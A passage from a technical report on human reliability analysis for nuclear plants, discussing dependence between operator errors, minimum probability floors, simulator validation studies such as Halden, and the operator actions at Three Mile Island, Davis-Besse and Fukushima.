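If nearly all of these apply, NRC advises assuming very high or complete dependence. If only one or two apply, the analyst has to judge how strong they are. In the valve example, the colleague is a different person working an hour later but uses the same label, so "moderate" dependence seems reasonable. The supervisor works at the same time and place as the colleague and uses the same cue, which supports a rating of "high".

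Another analyst could disagree about the level of dependence. Low dependence for both later checks gives a combined probability of 0.000035, while complete dependence for both gives 0.01, nearly 300 times as much.

The NRC's suggested values add to the uncertainty. For low to moderate dependence, the NRC expects the later action's HEP to rise by a factor of 3 to 10. An original HEP of 0.001 would become 0.003 to 0.01, whereas THERP gives 0.051 to 0.144. Two analysts who agree that dependence is low could differ by a factor of 17 if one uses the NRC's values and the other uses THERP.

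Many American analysts use EPRI's software, which takes them through questions about each pair of actions, covering the crew, cues, timing, location, number of staff and level of stress. This makes the choice easier to repeat, but analysts who look at actions in pairs can miss a problem that builds up over a long accident.

EPRI proposed stricter conditions for treating two actions as independent. The actions must serve different safety functions and be separated in time, and the crew must have succeeded at an intervening step in the accident sequence. This success matters because it suggests that the crew has recovered a correct understanding of the plant.

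### Limits on the combined claim

An analyst who has allowed for direct dependence may still calculate a very small probability of human failure. ONR's account of how to calculate human reliability therefore includes a *human performance limiting value* (HPLV), which is a floor on the combined probability of human failure in a fault sequence. The floor allows for indirect dependence and for unpredicted errors, which could dominate once the predicted ones appear very unlikely.

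ONR expects licensees to calculate the HEP for each action first, then replace these with conditional probabilities where one sequence contains several actions, and only then apply the HPLV. It warns against using the floor as a shortcut. In the valve example, an analyst who ignored dependence would get 0.000001. Applying a floor of 0.00001 would raise that tenfold, but the result would still be 76 times lower than the 0.00076 that the dependence analysis gave. NRC's later guidance on SPAR-H also puts the step for dependence before the one for the minimum value.

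ONR's guide sets no HPLV, but inspectors may question the reliance on people when a licensee claims a value below 0.00001, whether for one action or several combined. They may also check that the licensee has examined dependence and working conditions across the whole sequence and considered reasonable ways to reduce the risk. A licensee with good answers can still claim a lower value.

### Where the floors come from

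Barry Kirwan, who developed NARA, and his colleagues argued for HPLVs in a 2008 conference paper, "Quantifying the Unimaginable". NARA has several HPLVs for different conditions. According to EPRI, NARA's descriptions suggest that these apply to one function at a time. ONR uses the same term for a limit on the whole fault sequence, so a value from NARA may not suit ONR's purpose without further justification.

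In its 2005 guidance, NRC suggested a floor of about 0.00001 on the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence, unless the analyst can justify a lower value. NRC reasoned that analysts can rarely rule out unusual events that their models omit, such as a heart attack. It did not calculate how often a heart attack would disable a crew, and other crew members could often take over. The example is a reason to think some floor might be sensible, but it does not support 0.00001 in particular.

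EPRI suggested a floor of 0.00001 for a group of actions with low dependence and 0.000001 for one with very low dependence, which requires, among other things, an alarm to prompt the later action. If the actions meet its conditions for independence, EPRI would use the calculated probability without a floor.

The French method MERMOS, which EPRI also describes, accounts for unknown causes by adding a small residual probability to the total probability of all the ways of failing that analysts can identify. Unlike a floor, which changes only results below it, this residual increases every result, though negligibly when the identified probability is large.

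In *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) make the most detailed case against routine floors. They would use a floor mainly to test whether it changes a decision. The table compares the values.

| Source | Value | What it applies to | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONR | 0.00001 | One action or several combined | None; prompts closer scrutiny |
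| NRC | About 0.00001 | All human failures in a sequence | Analysts cannot rule out rare events |
| EPRI | 0.00001 or 0.000001 | Groups of actions with low or very low dependence | Expert judgement |
| MERMOS | 0.00001 to 0.0001, added to the result | One function | Nobody can foresee every way of failing |
| Presley and colleagues | 0.00001 or 0.000001 | All combinations, as a test | Past use and convenience |

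None of these values comes from counting how often crews fail at several actions in a row. Later guidance often copied the NRC's suggestion of 0.00001, so the number's repeated appearance is weak evidence that it is right.

### The dispute over floors

One practical reason for a floor is to avoid discarding sequences by mistake. A probabilistic safety analysis can generate a huge number of failure combinations, so the software discards those below a chosen frequency. NRC warns that if an analyst gives three actions a provisional HEP of 0.01 each and multiplies them without considering dependence, the sequence may disappear from the results. The error is then hard to find because reviewers never see the sequence.

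A floor can keep such sequences visible, but analysts can also find them by temporarily setting every HEP to a high value, such as 1, and seeing which combinations appear. Presley and colleagues point out that a sequence found this way can still drop out of the final calculation if the analyst then wrongly assumes independence.

The models also probably leave out causes of failure. Presley and colleagues cite a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved six to twelve small failures that were insignificant alone but serious in combination. Analysts typically assume that crews are well trained and trust their procedures, that components either work or fail completely, and that unrelated faults do not seriously distract anyone. In a real accident, several of these assumptions can be false at once.

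Presley and colleagues nevertheless oppose applying a floor everywhere. They argue that a weak safety culture can damage equipment as well as human performance, yet analysts do not usually add a general penalty to equipment failure rates for it. They expect other safeguards, such as monitoring the organisation's performance, to deal with the problem. This is a fair point about consistency, but the equipment figures could equally be too optimistic.

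Their arithmetical objection is stronger. Suppose an accident starts once in ten years, and either of two different combinations of human errors would damage the reactor. A floor of 0.00001 on the probability of each combination gives a total damage frequency of 0.000002 a year. But if the floor represents one crew member's heart attack, the same heart attack accounts for both combinations, and the correct total is 0.000001. With fifty combinations, the calculation would count the heart attack fifty times.

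Floors can also hide differences between accidents. A sequence with five chances for the crew to recover may receive the same value as one with three. Managers who use the analysis to choose what to improve could then spend money on the wrong problem. Even if they choose the right sequence, they cannot learn from the floor what to change, because it represents causes that nobody has identified. EPRI warned that at plants with many backup systems, floors could become one of the largest contributors to the calculated risk.

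American practice reflected this disagreement. Of the six utilities that answered an EPRI survey in 2010, three used no floor for combined actions. The others used floors between 0.00001 and 0.0000005, and one of them used different floors at two of its plants. EPRI also reported that a floor of 0.00001 had moved some plant problems out of NRC's lowest risk category, particularly problems during shutdown, when safety depends heavily on operators.

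EPRI works for an industry that benefits from lower calculated risks, and both publications reflect its research, so its proposed values should be examined carefully. This does not weaken the double-counting argument, which anyone can check.

Presley and colleagues recommend starting with a best estimate that includes dependence but normally has no floor. The analyst then repeats the calculation with a floor of 0.00001 or 0.000001 on every combination, though Presley and colleagues acknowledge that neither value has a particular technical basis. If the higher risk from the second calculation would not affect the decision, the analyst records the result and stops. If it would, the analyst identifies the accidents responsible and describes how each would unfold, including what would help the crew notice and correct its mistakes.

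This seems the better approach for deciding what to improve, because it preserves the ranking of accidents while showing how much the results depend on the floor. The approach is less reassuring when a safety case is acceptable only if the probability of human failure is very low. In the valve example, low dependence throughout gives 0.000035, which is above both floors. The result falls below 0.00001 only if the analyst treats at least one of the later checks as fully independent. Reviewers would therefore do well to examine the evidence for independence before they argue about the floor.

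## Simulator experiments and validation trials

The best way to learn how crews make mistakes, and how long they take to correct them, is to watch crews handle an accident. Real accidents are too rare for this, so researchers and designers use full-scope simulators, which reproduce a control room and connect it to a computer model of the plant. Researchers test predictions about crews in general, while designers test whether crews can operate one particular plant safely.

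### The Halden experiment

Between 2007 and 2011, an international group compared analysts' predictions with how real crews performed. According to NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), fourteen crews of licensed operators, all from one plant, each spent three days at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often crews would fail at specified actions, using methods that included THERP, HEART and SPAR-H. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

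Each crew faced two accidents, each in an easy and a complex version. In the first accident, a tube broke inside a steam generator and radioactive reactor water leaked into the steam side. The crew had to find the leaking generator and isolate it, then cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the complex version, a steam pipe also broke and the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak were missing.

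In the second accident, the steam generators lose their water supply and begin to boil dry. The crew has to start *bleed and feed* before the generators are empty, which means pumping water directly into the reactor and letting coolant out through relief valves. In the complex version, two of the three generators had faulty level gauges. Under the procedure, crews should start bleed and feed when the level in two generators falls below 12 per cent, but the gauges would never show this.

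| Action | Failures, easy version | Failures, complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators boil dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

(Simulator problems reduced the second accident to ten crews.)

The complications made little difference to cooling the reactor or lowering its pressure, which crews had practised often and for which they had clear procedures. Most of the extra failures came when information about the fault was missing or false.

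Near the end of the complex tube rupture scenario, a relief valve stayed slightly open after the crew tried to close it, and the crew had five minutes to shut a second valve behind it. Seven crews had a position indicator that correctly showed the relief valve as open, and all of them shut the second valve in time. The indicator showed the relief valve as closed for the other seven crews, none of whom shut the second valve in time.

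In most of these failures, the crew completed the task after the time limit. Every crew eventually isolated the leaking generator, and the researchers had based some time limits on trainers' expectations rather than on when the plant would suffer damage. A failure rate of one in two therefore doesn't mean that half of these crews would have damaged a reactor.

Some of the successes are also misleading. Of the three crews that started bleed and feed in time despite the faulty gauges, two started it because their own earlier actions had raised the reactor's pressure, and high pressure is a separate reason to start. The third crew worked out that the gauges were wrong, but an expert gave it the lowest mark for then waiting too long. That crew succeeded partly because it had been slow at an earlier task, which left more water in the steam generators.

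### How the predictions compared

For some tube-rupture actions, the analysts' highest predicted error probability was about 100 times the lowest, even after the researchers excluded the most extreme prediction at each end. For the second accident, the highest was usually ten times the lowest or slightly more.

Many teams underestimated how likely crews were to fail at the hardest actions. Some assumed diagnosis ended when the crew chose a procedure, but crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition while following it. Others described the right difficulties but did not raise their probability estimates to match.

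No method was consistently cautious. A method that gave some of the highest probabilities for one action could give some of the lowest for another. The NRC therefore concludes that regulators should not use a particular method for screening on the assumption that it will always err on the safe side.

The experiment could not test the predictions for easy actions very well. If all fourteen crews succeed, the researchers' calculation gives a 90 per cent range for the error probability of about 0.0001 to 0.13, so predictions of 0.001 and 0.1 would both fit. The researchers therefore gave more weight to whether analysts had ranked the actions correctly and identified the real difficulties.

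The results are also evidence about the rules for dependence. All seven crews that missed the deadline for bleed and feed still started it within the next 25 minutes, before the estimated start of damage to the reactor core. Most analysts had used rules based on THERP, and their predictions were too pessimistic. If dependence had been high, with about a one-in-two chance of failing again, all seven crews would recover in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. With moderate dependence, all seven would recover about a third of the time, so the experiment does not rule out moderate dependence.

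Once the generators were dry, the faulty gauges showed flat lines at different levels. This new information made the fault easier to see and gave the crews a reason to reconsider, which may explain the recoveries. NRC concludes that analysts should look at how the plant and its signals change after the first error, not only at whether the same people are using the same procedure.

### The American experiment

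Each method at Halden was used by only one team, except SPAR-H, which had two, so it was hard to tell whether a poor prediction came from the method or the team. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by having nine teams apply four methods, with at least two teams for each. The analysts could also visit the plant and interview its trainers, as they would for a real safety analysis.

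Four crews took part, using their own plant's training simulator. One crew missed the last scenario because of a simulator fault.

| Action | Time allowed | Crews' times | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a leaking steam generator, with no complications | 2–3 hours | 14–21 minutes | 0 of 3 |
| Start bleed and feed despite a false reading of water flow | 45 minutes | 10–17 minutes | 0 of 4 |
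| Isolate a leaking generator and control its pressure during another emergency | 40 minutes | 11–95 minutes to isolate it | 3 of 4 |
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps and start a pump that protects their seals | 7–9 minutes | 5–9 minutes to stop them; nobody started the other pump | 4 of 4 |

The second row shows the value of specific training. A pump appeared to be sending water to a steam generator, but an open valve was diverting the flow. The problem had occurred at the plant before, and the crews had trained for it. All four crews noticed that the generator's water level kept falling.

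The third row, like the Halden results, depends on how failure is defined. The purpose of the action was to prevent the generator's relief valve from opening. Three of the four crews achieved this, but only one completed the required steps within 40 minutes.

The predictions were closer together than at Halden, and teams using the same method usually differed by a factor of ten or less. But for the simplest action, isolating a leaking generator with no complications, the nine predictions spanned a factor of almost 1,000, even though every team rated it the easiest. Most teams also underestimated the hardest action, which all four crews failed.

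Teams sometimes reached similar numbers by different reasoning. Two teams used ASEP, an American method that estimates the chance of a wrong diagnosis mainly from the time available. For starting bleed and feed, one team treated diagnostic errors as negligible compared with errors in carrying out the action, while the other gave diagnosis much more weight. A plant manager might therefore improve the controls after reading the first analysis, but the displays after reading the second.

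The two ASEP teams also drew opposite conclusions from interviews with trainers about the hardest action. One believed the crews' experience would help them, and the other believed the crews' training was inadequate. Forester and colleagues stress that two or three teams per method are too few to show which method is best. The results do show that a similar number from a second analyst does not necessarily confirm the first analyst's explanation.

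### How much crews differ in speed

A safety case often gives a single estimate of how long an action takes, but crews' times vary widely. In the complex tube rupture scenario at Halden, crews took an average of 5 minutes 50 seconds to finish lowering the reactor's pressure once they reached that step. The fastest took 2 minutes 22 seconds and the slowest 16 minutes 26 seconds. The slowest crew spent five minutes meeting about a minor pump problem, then another five moving to the next step of the procedure.

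In the earlier worked example of the thirty-minute rule, the crew needed twelve minutes to bring in a second water supply and finished six minutes before the deadline. If the slowest crew took nearly three times as long, it would need about 34 minutes and miss the deadline by 16 minutes. The compulsory wait would not help, because this delay comes after the diagnosis.

The American results suggest that a crew's speed varies with the task and the scenario, so the licensee could not simply identify slow crews and retrain them, though four crews are a very small sample. The crew that started bleed and feed fastest was also the fastest to isolate the leaking generator in the simple scenario. In the complicated scenario it was the slowest, at 95 minutes, because it was working through other emergency procedures that took priority. Another crew isolated the generator after 11 minutes but took 83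 to stop the last of the pumps that were keeping the reactor's pressure high.

Complications increase the spread of times as well as the average. Crews took 14 to 21 minutes to isolate the leaking generator in the simple scenario, and 11 to 95 minutes in the complicated one. A licensee that times crews only in a standard version of an accident could therefore badly underestimate how long the slowest crew would take in a confusing one.

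### Testing a whole control room

To test whether a new control room's displays, procedures, training and staffing work together, designers have real crews run realistic scenarios on a simulator that closely matches the near-final design. This is called *integrated system validation*, and the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) describes what the agency expects from it.

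The designer first chooses a sample of scenarios. It should cover normal operation, equipment failures, accidents and display failures, along with the human actions that matter most in the plant's probabilistic safety analysis. The NRC warns against choosing only scenarios that crews are likely to pass, or textbook accidents they know well. The Halden results support this warning, because a designer who tested only the easy versions would have seen very few failures.

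The crews should resemble the people who will run the plant. Members of the design team are unsuitable because they know how the displays are supposed to work. The designer also has to avoid picking unusually good crews, and should test the smallest permitted crew as well as the normal one.

The designer sets the pass criteria before the trial. In the cooling example, a crew might pass if the second water supply is running before the tank empties. Other measurements, such as workload and how well the crew understands the plant's condition, help to explain the result. The designer needs both. The Halden crews that started bleed and feed for the wrong reason, for example, would have passed a test that measured only the outcome.

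When a trial reveals a problem, the designer records it as a *human engineering discrepancy*, judges how serious it is, and corrects it if necessary. If a crew misses a pass criterion, the designer must resolve the problem before treating the design as validated. This often requires another trial.

The hardest judgement is what caused a failure. The crews are a sample of future operators, so if one crew in eight misses an alarm, a similar proportion of real crews might miss it too, unless the failing crew was unusual in some way that the licensee can prevent. The designer may be tempted to blame the crew anyway, because retraining it costs less than redesigning the alarm.

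The hardest scenario in the American experiment produced the sort of finding that a validation trial should, although the experiment was not one. The crews lost two kinds of cooling for the seals on the reactor coolant pumps, while an unrelated electrical failure set off many other alarms. They noticed the loss after four to six minutes. Their procedures included a step for starting the pump that would have protected the seals, but no crew completed it in time. They had practised this loss only as part of a general power failure.

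Because all four crews failed, a designer would have little reason to blame any one of them. The designer could move the step earlier, add a more prominent alarm, change the training or start the pump automatically. The change would then need to be tested on crews that had not seen the scenario, since the original four would be looking for the problem.

### International standards and staged trials

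Among international standards, IEC 61771 covers the verification and validation of main control rooms in nuclear plants, and ISO 11064-7 covers the evaluation of control centres in any industry. ONR does not prescribe one form of trial, but its preference for realistic evidence applies to trials too. The later discussion of UK reactor designs covers the plans that designers have put to ONR.

If the only trial comes at the end of a project, the designer has already built most of the control room, so changes are expensive and there is pressure to explain failures away. In *Multi-stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019), the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, sets out an alternative in which designers run a series of validations as the design develops.

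In the cooling example, operators might first try the new displays on a few desktop screens, then practise the water-supply task on a partial simulator, and finally handle a whole accident in the complete control room. The early trials would reveal simple problems while they are still easy to fix, so that the final trial could be used to test how the parts work together.

Evidence from an early trial counts only if the relevant part of the design stays the same. For example, if the designer later moves the tank level display to another screen, the original timings may no longer apply. The licensee therefore needs a record of which version of the design each crew used and what has changed since.

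### Crews know they are in a simulator

Operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and usually soon. In the American scenarios, the first fault came within about two minutes of the start. A crew on a real night shift may have seen nothing unusual for months. Simulator trials therefore probably underestimate how long real crews take to notice the first sign of trouble. They are likely to represent the response more realistically after alarms have made the emergency obvious.

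Decisions in a simulator also have less serious consequences, because the instructor can reset everything afterwards. In a real plant, bleed and feed releases reactor coolant inside the containment building, which could mean a long and expensive clean-up. A real crew may hesitate for that reason, or keep trying to restore the normal water supply.

Simulators can also make crews look worse than they are. The Halden crews had three people, fewer than they would have had in a real emergency. The operator who normally watched the generator levels had to take over an absent colleague's work, which made the faulty gauges harder to notice. The crews also used computer screens, although their own plant had conventional panels. They had trained on the screens beforehand, and the researchers saw no serious difficulties using the screens in the faulty-gauge scenario.

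Work outside the control room is especially hard to reproduce in a simulator. At Halden, one expert answered the crews' telephone calls and played the field operators, the safety engineer and the plant's managers. The researchers decided in advance how field work would turn out, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether a field operator could find a valve in the dark.

These effects work in different directions, so an analyst cannot correct for them by multiplying every simulator result by the same number. The NRC cites the lack of realism as one reason analysts cannot use simulator failure rates directly in a plant's probabilistic safety analysis.

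### What twenty successes can prove

Even a perfectly realistic trial would include too few crews to demonstrate a very low error rate. Suppose the true probability of failure is p and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a perfect record, the analyst sets this chance at 5 per cent:

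(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 successes in 20 trials, the licensee can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.14, or about one in seven. The trials alone do not support a stronger claim.

| Trials, all successful | 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 14 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 |

(The Halden researchers' upper figure of 0.13 for fourteen successes is lower because they used a Bayesian calculation, which combines the results with a starting assumption about the failure rate.)

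Supporting a claimed failure probability of 0.001 would take 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. The Halden researchers tested two crews a week, so at that rate 3,000 crews would take nearly 29 years. Reusing crews would be quicker, but they would soon recognise the scenario, and their later successes would be weak evidence of how they would handle a surprise.

Small trials are much better at finding faults that often cause failure than faults that rarely do. If a confusing display makes one crew in five fail, a trial with eight crews has an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. If the display makes one crew in a hundred fail, the chance is only 8 per cent. A successful trial can therefore show that an action is feasible and that the design probably has no serious fault, but it cannot prove that operators will almost never fail.

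### Collecting data from many simulators

Researchers can get larger samples by combining results. In *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*, Bye (2018), of the Halden project, asked whether such data could replace human reliability methods altogether. Plants already run simulator sessions for training, so researchers can collect a lot of data without organising special experiments.

The NRC developed a system for this called SACADA with the South Texas Project, the plant that also hosted the American experiment. When trainers write a scenario, they record what makes each task easy or difficult, such as how clearly an alarm indicates the problem. After the session, the crew and trainers record how well each task went and what caused any difficulty. Analysts can then compare performance on tasks with similar conditions, even across different scenarios.

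HuREX, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's system, uses recordings of crews responding to simulated emergencies to estimate error probabilities. For each type of task, such as reading a value or operating a control, researchers divide the number of errors by the number of times operators had to do the task.

Researchers can also get more data from each person by using short tasks. Massaiu and Fernandes did this in the 2017 Halden display experiment described earlier, asking 16 operators brief questions instead of running them through whole accident scenarios. But these tasks left out most of what made the complex Halden scenarios difficult, including competing goals, long procedures and disagreements within the crew.

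The same trade-off limits the larger databases. Operators read gauges and operate controls many times in every session, so researchers can estimate error rates for these tasks fairly well. But operators rarely have to work out that two of three gauges are wrong while also trying to restore a water supply. Pooling that task with ordinary gauge readings would produce a larger sample and a lower error rate, but that rate would be of little use in estimating how often crews fail in the accident where seven out of ten did.

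## What accidents and plant events show about operator error

Real accidents surprise crews in a way simulator trials cannot, and investigators can trace mistakes that staff made days or years earlier. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania involved human actions before the fault, at its start and in response to it.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

In the early hours of 28 March, Unit 2 was running at 97 per cent power. Workers were trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil. Water probably leaked into an air line that controls valves, and the main feedwater pumps stopped. In a modern safety case, the workers' action would count as Type B, meaning an action that starts a fault.

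Emergency feedwater pumps then started automatically, but a closed valve blocked each of their two lines. Staff had shut both valves for a test two days earlier. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, thought staff had probably never reopened them, though it could not rule out a later mistake. Leaving them shut after the test would be a Type A error.

| Time after the pumps stopped | What happened |
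|---|---|
| 3 seconds | A relief valve opens to limit the reactor's pressure |
| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open |
| 14 seconds | An operator sees the emergency feedwater pumps running, but misses the lights showing closed valves |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts automatically, pumping water into the reactor |
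| About 4½ minutes | Operators stop one injection pump and cut back the other |
| 8 minutes | An operator finds the closed feedwater valves and opens them |
| 1 hour 13 minutes to 1 hour 41 minutes | Operators stop the main coolant pumps, which are shaking |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a second valve behind the relief valve, stopping the leak |

The commission concluded that the closed feedwater valves, which get a lot of attention in accounts of the accident, made little difference to the outcome beyond distracting the crew. The decisive action was cutting back the injection, a Type C action. About half the core melted, but the commission found that the accident would have been a relatively minor incident if the crew had left the injection running.

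### Why the crew cut back the injection

No instrument measured the water level in the reactor. Operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that controls the pressure with a cushion of steam at the top. Normally the reactor is full when the pressuriser is. But the stuck valve was at the top of the pressuriser. As pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system turned to steam and pushed more water up into the tank, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water.

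The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure and might damage the pipes. When they saw the level climbing with the injection pumps running, they reduced the flow. A light on the panel seemed to show that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received no signal to stay open. The operators also had more than a hundred alarms to attend to.

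Some evidence pointed the other way. Pressure was falling, which did not fit with a system that had too much water, and the pipe beyond the relief valve was hot. But the valve had leaked for weeks, so the crew was used to a hot pipe, and its training had not covered low pressure combined with a high level. The operators' action was reasonable given what they had learned, although they might have caught the mistake if they had taken the pressure more seriously. They had two extra hours but did not close the second valve until a supervisor arriving from the next shift suggested it.

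Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, and they cut back the injection because the pressuriser level was rising. The reactor was at low power, and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, recommended warning other plants, but no clear warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

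### Davis-Besse, 1985

Davis-Besse had a more serious event on 9 June 1985, which the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs from plant records and interviews. At 1:35 a.m. one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically thirty seconds later. Two steam valves then closed when they should have stayed open, cutting off the steam that drove the other pump.

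The steam generators began to boil dry. An operator knew that the emergency feedwater system would soon start automatically, but decided to start it early, as his training encouraged. He went to a panel behind the main console, where two columns of five small buttons sat at knee height. He pressed the top button in each column, for low steam pressure, instead of the fourth, for low water level. This signaled that both generators had broken steam lines, and the system correctly responded by shutting off the emergency water to both.

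He stood to gain little by pressing the buttons. The automatic system had detected low water in one generator four seconds earlier, and it detected low water in the other generator five seconds after he pressed them.

The operator had never used these buttons, and the simulator he trained on did not include them. The company had told the NRC in January 1985 that the buttons needed redesigning, but it did not plan to finish the change until late 1986. In its own analysis, it had predicted that someone could block the emergency water by pressing the wrong buttons.

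The shift supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute, but two valves failed to reopen and both emergency pumps had stopped after running too fast. Badly adjusted switches had probably disabled the valves, and the NRC found that straightforward tests could have revealed the likely causes of both failures. Without these existing faults, the operator's mistake would have had no significant effect.

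### The recovery outside the control room

By 1:44 a.m. the crew had tried everything it could from the control room. Staff ran to the equipment, some of it behind locked doors and a padlocked hatch three levels below. Two operators opened the stuck valves by hand in about three and a half minutes. The assistant shift supervisor prepared a small electric pump by opening four valves and fitting fuses. This took him about four minutes, while other operators had needed 15 to 20 minutes when they walked through the job.

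Two equipment operators had less success with the emergency pumps. The company's training coordinator said they had learned how to restart the pumps, but neither had ever done it. One barely moved the valve that admits steam, partly because he was afraid of damaging something. A more experienced colleague arrived and opened it with a wrench. NRC estimated that the two operators' inexperience caused a delay of about five minutes.

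Water from the electric pump reached a steam generator at about 1:51, and water from the emergency pumps followed within a few minutes. The generators had been without feedwater for nearly 12 minutes. If nobody had acted, the core would have started to uncover about 37 minutes after a complete loss of feedwater, under cautious assumptions.

A British design basis analysis would give this recovery no credit, because it happened well within the first thirty minutes. That seems right even though the recovery worked. The walkthrough times for the electric pump were far too long, while a training record would have made restarting the emergency pumps look easy. A licensee could not have predicted from either source that the crew would succeed with about 25 minutes to spare.

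The supervisor also delayed bleed and feed, the last-resort method that crews used at Halden, although the emergency procedure called for it once both steam generators were dry. He held back because he expected the pumps to return at any moment and knew that the released coolant would take days to clean up. He called it "a pretty drastic step". The dry condition was also hard to read from the instruments. The procedure defined "dry" partly as a level below 8 inches, on a gauge marked from 0 to 250, and the computer display meant to make such conditions clear was out of order.

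The first water arrived less than three minutes after the generators met the procedure's definition, so the delay did no harm. The delay is still good evidence that real crews may hesitate where simulator crews would act.

Then the relief valve stuck open, as one had in 1977 and at Three Mile Island in 1979, and again the panel suggested that it had closed. After Three Mile Island, the plant had installed a monitor that detects flow through the valve, but its small dials were about seven feet away and the operator did not look at them. He closed the second valve as a precaution. When he reopened it two minutes later, the relief valve had closed by itself.

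### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, 2011

The crew at Davis-Besse knew it had no feedwater, but the people in charge at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 in Japan did not know whether the main cooling system was working.

The unit had two isolation condensers, which cool a reactor without pumps. Steam rises into pipes running through a tank of water, condenses and flows back by gravity. Both started automatically after the earthquake on 11 March 2011. They cooled the reactor faster than its operating rules allowed, so the operators shut them off, then turned one on and off to control the cooling rate. That one happened to be off when the tsunami flooded the power supplies about fifty minutes after the earthquake.

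The loss of power blanked the control panels, so the operators could no longer see any valve positions. The power loss also triggered the logic that closes the condensers' valves when a pipe breaks, because the designers had made it treat a lost signal as a break. The site's emergency centre continued to believe that a condenser was running, partly because someone had reported steam coming from its vent. According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, nobody on the shift had operated the condensers before, so nobody knew how much steam to expect. Staff who went to check the equipment turned back when they found high radiation.

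At 18:18 a few indicator lights came back and showed two valves closed. The operators opened them and saw steam, but it soon stopped. Fearing that the condenser's tank had run dry, they closed one of the valves seven minutes later. Measurements months later showed that the tank was still about two-thirds full. Opening the valves might not have saved the core, because fuel was probably already uncovered by the time the operators opened them, and other valves inside the containment may have been partly shut.

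An analyst would probably have given a low error probability for opening a condenser valve, because the action takes one switch. The difficulty was knowing that the valve needed to be opened. This is why ONR makes adequate information a separate condition for crediting an action, and an analyst has to ask whether that information would still be available after the event that makes it necessary.

### Counting errors across events

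A single accident cannot show which kinds of error are common. In *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, Gertman, Hallbert and colleagues (2002) looked for a pattern in 37 events at American plants. They drew on the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how much closer an event brought a plant to core damage. They read the event reports, listed each human error and classified it as latent (hidden until the event) or active (made while responding to it).

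The events involved about 270 identified errors, roughly seven per event, and latent errors outnumbered active ones by about four to one. The latent errors included design mistakes, maintenance slips and failures to fix known problems, so the category is wider than the Type A actions in a safety case.

The ratio is a good reason to look beyond the control room, but it does not mean that control room crews are four times as reliable as everyone else. Designers and maintenance staff have years to make latent errors, while a crew may have half an hour to make active ones. The sample also consists of events that became serious, which is more likely when some of the equipment is already broken. If the valves and pumps at Davis-Besse had worked, pressing the wrong buttons would have been a mistake that lasted a minute, and few people outside the plant would have heard about it.

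### How risk models treat each type

Probabilistic safety analysis handles Type A errors fairly well. Suppose technicians test a pump every 30 days and leave its valve shut after one test in 300. If only the next test would reveal the mistake, the pump has a 1 in 300 chance of being unavailable when a fault occurs. If an operator reliably checks the valve every day, a mistake lasts at most one of the 30 days, and that chance falls to about 1 in 9,000. The analyst puts this probability in the fault tree beside the pump's mechanical failures. ONR also expects the model to include common causes, such as a technician miscalibrating every gauge in the same way.

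For Type B errors at full power, analysts often use the recorded frequency of each fault, which already includes faults that people caused. ONR asks them to justify that the records capture those human actions adequately. This shortcut leaves out the cause of each fault. If a worker isolates the wrong electrical supply, the same mistake might stop the main pump and disable its backup, but a model that records only "main pump stops" will treat the backup as working.

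Type C actions usually appear as branches in an *event tree*, a diagram of the ways an accident could develop. At each of these branches, the crew either performs a required action or fails to. *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, an account of the Idaho laboratory's research, cites an earlier NRC survey of plants' own risk models. In pressurised water reactors, failure to start bleed and feed accounted for 1 to 10 per cent of the calculated frequency of core damage, averaging 4 per cent. In some models, a single human action was involved in as much as 40 per cent of that frequency.

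### Wrong actions after a wrong diagnosis

Those branches mostly represent errors of omission. At Three Mile Island, emergency injection did start, so a model that covered only whether it would start would have recorded a success. The core melted because the crew then cut the injection back, which was an error of commission.

ONR expects analysts to search systematically for ways operators could misdiagnose a fault, and to include the unneeded actions that might follow. It suggests putting actions that change the course of an accident in the event tree, and actions that needlessly switch off systems in the fault trees. NRC's 2005 guidance has a separate chapter on errors of commission, and acknowledges that analysts treat human performance inconsistently.

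A plant needs a limited number of operator actions in each accident, but operators could take a vast number of harmful ones, so analysts need a way to narrow the search. The NRC sponsored a framework for learning from operating experience that led to a method called ATHEANA, in which analysts look for combinations of plant conditions and working conditions that would make a wrong action seem right. In CESA, a Swiss method, analysts start with actions that operators normally take and look for accidents in which the same actions would do harm. Cutting back injection when the pressuriser fills is a good candidate for analysis by either method.

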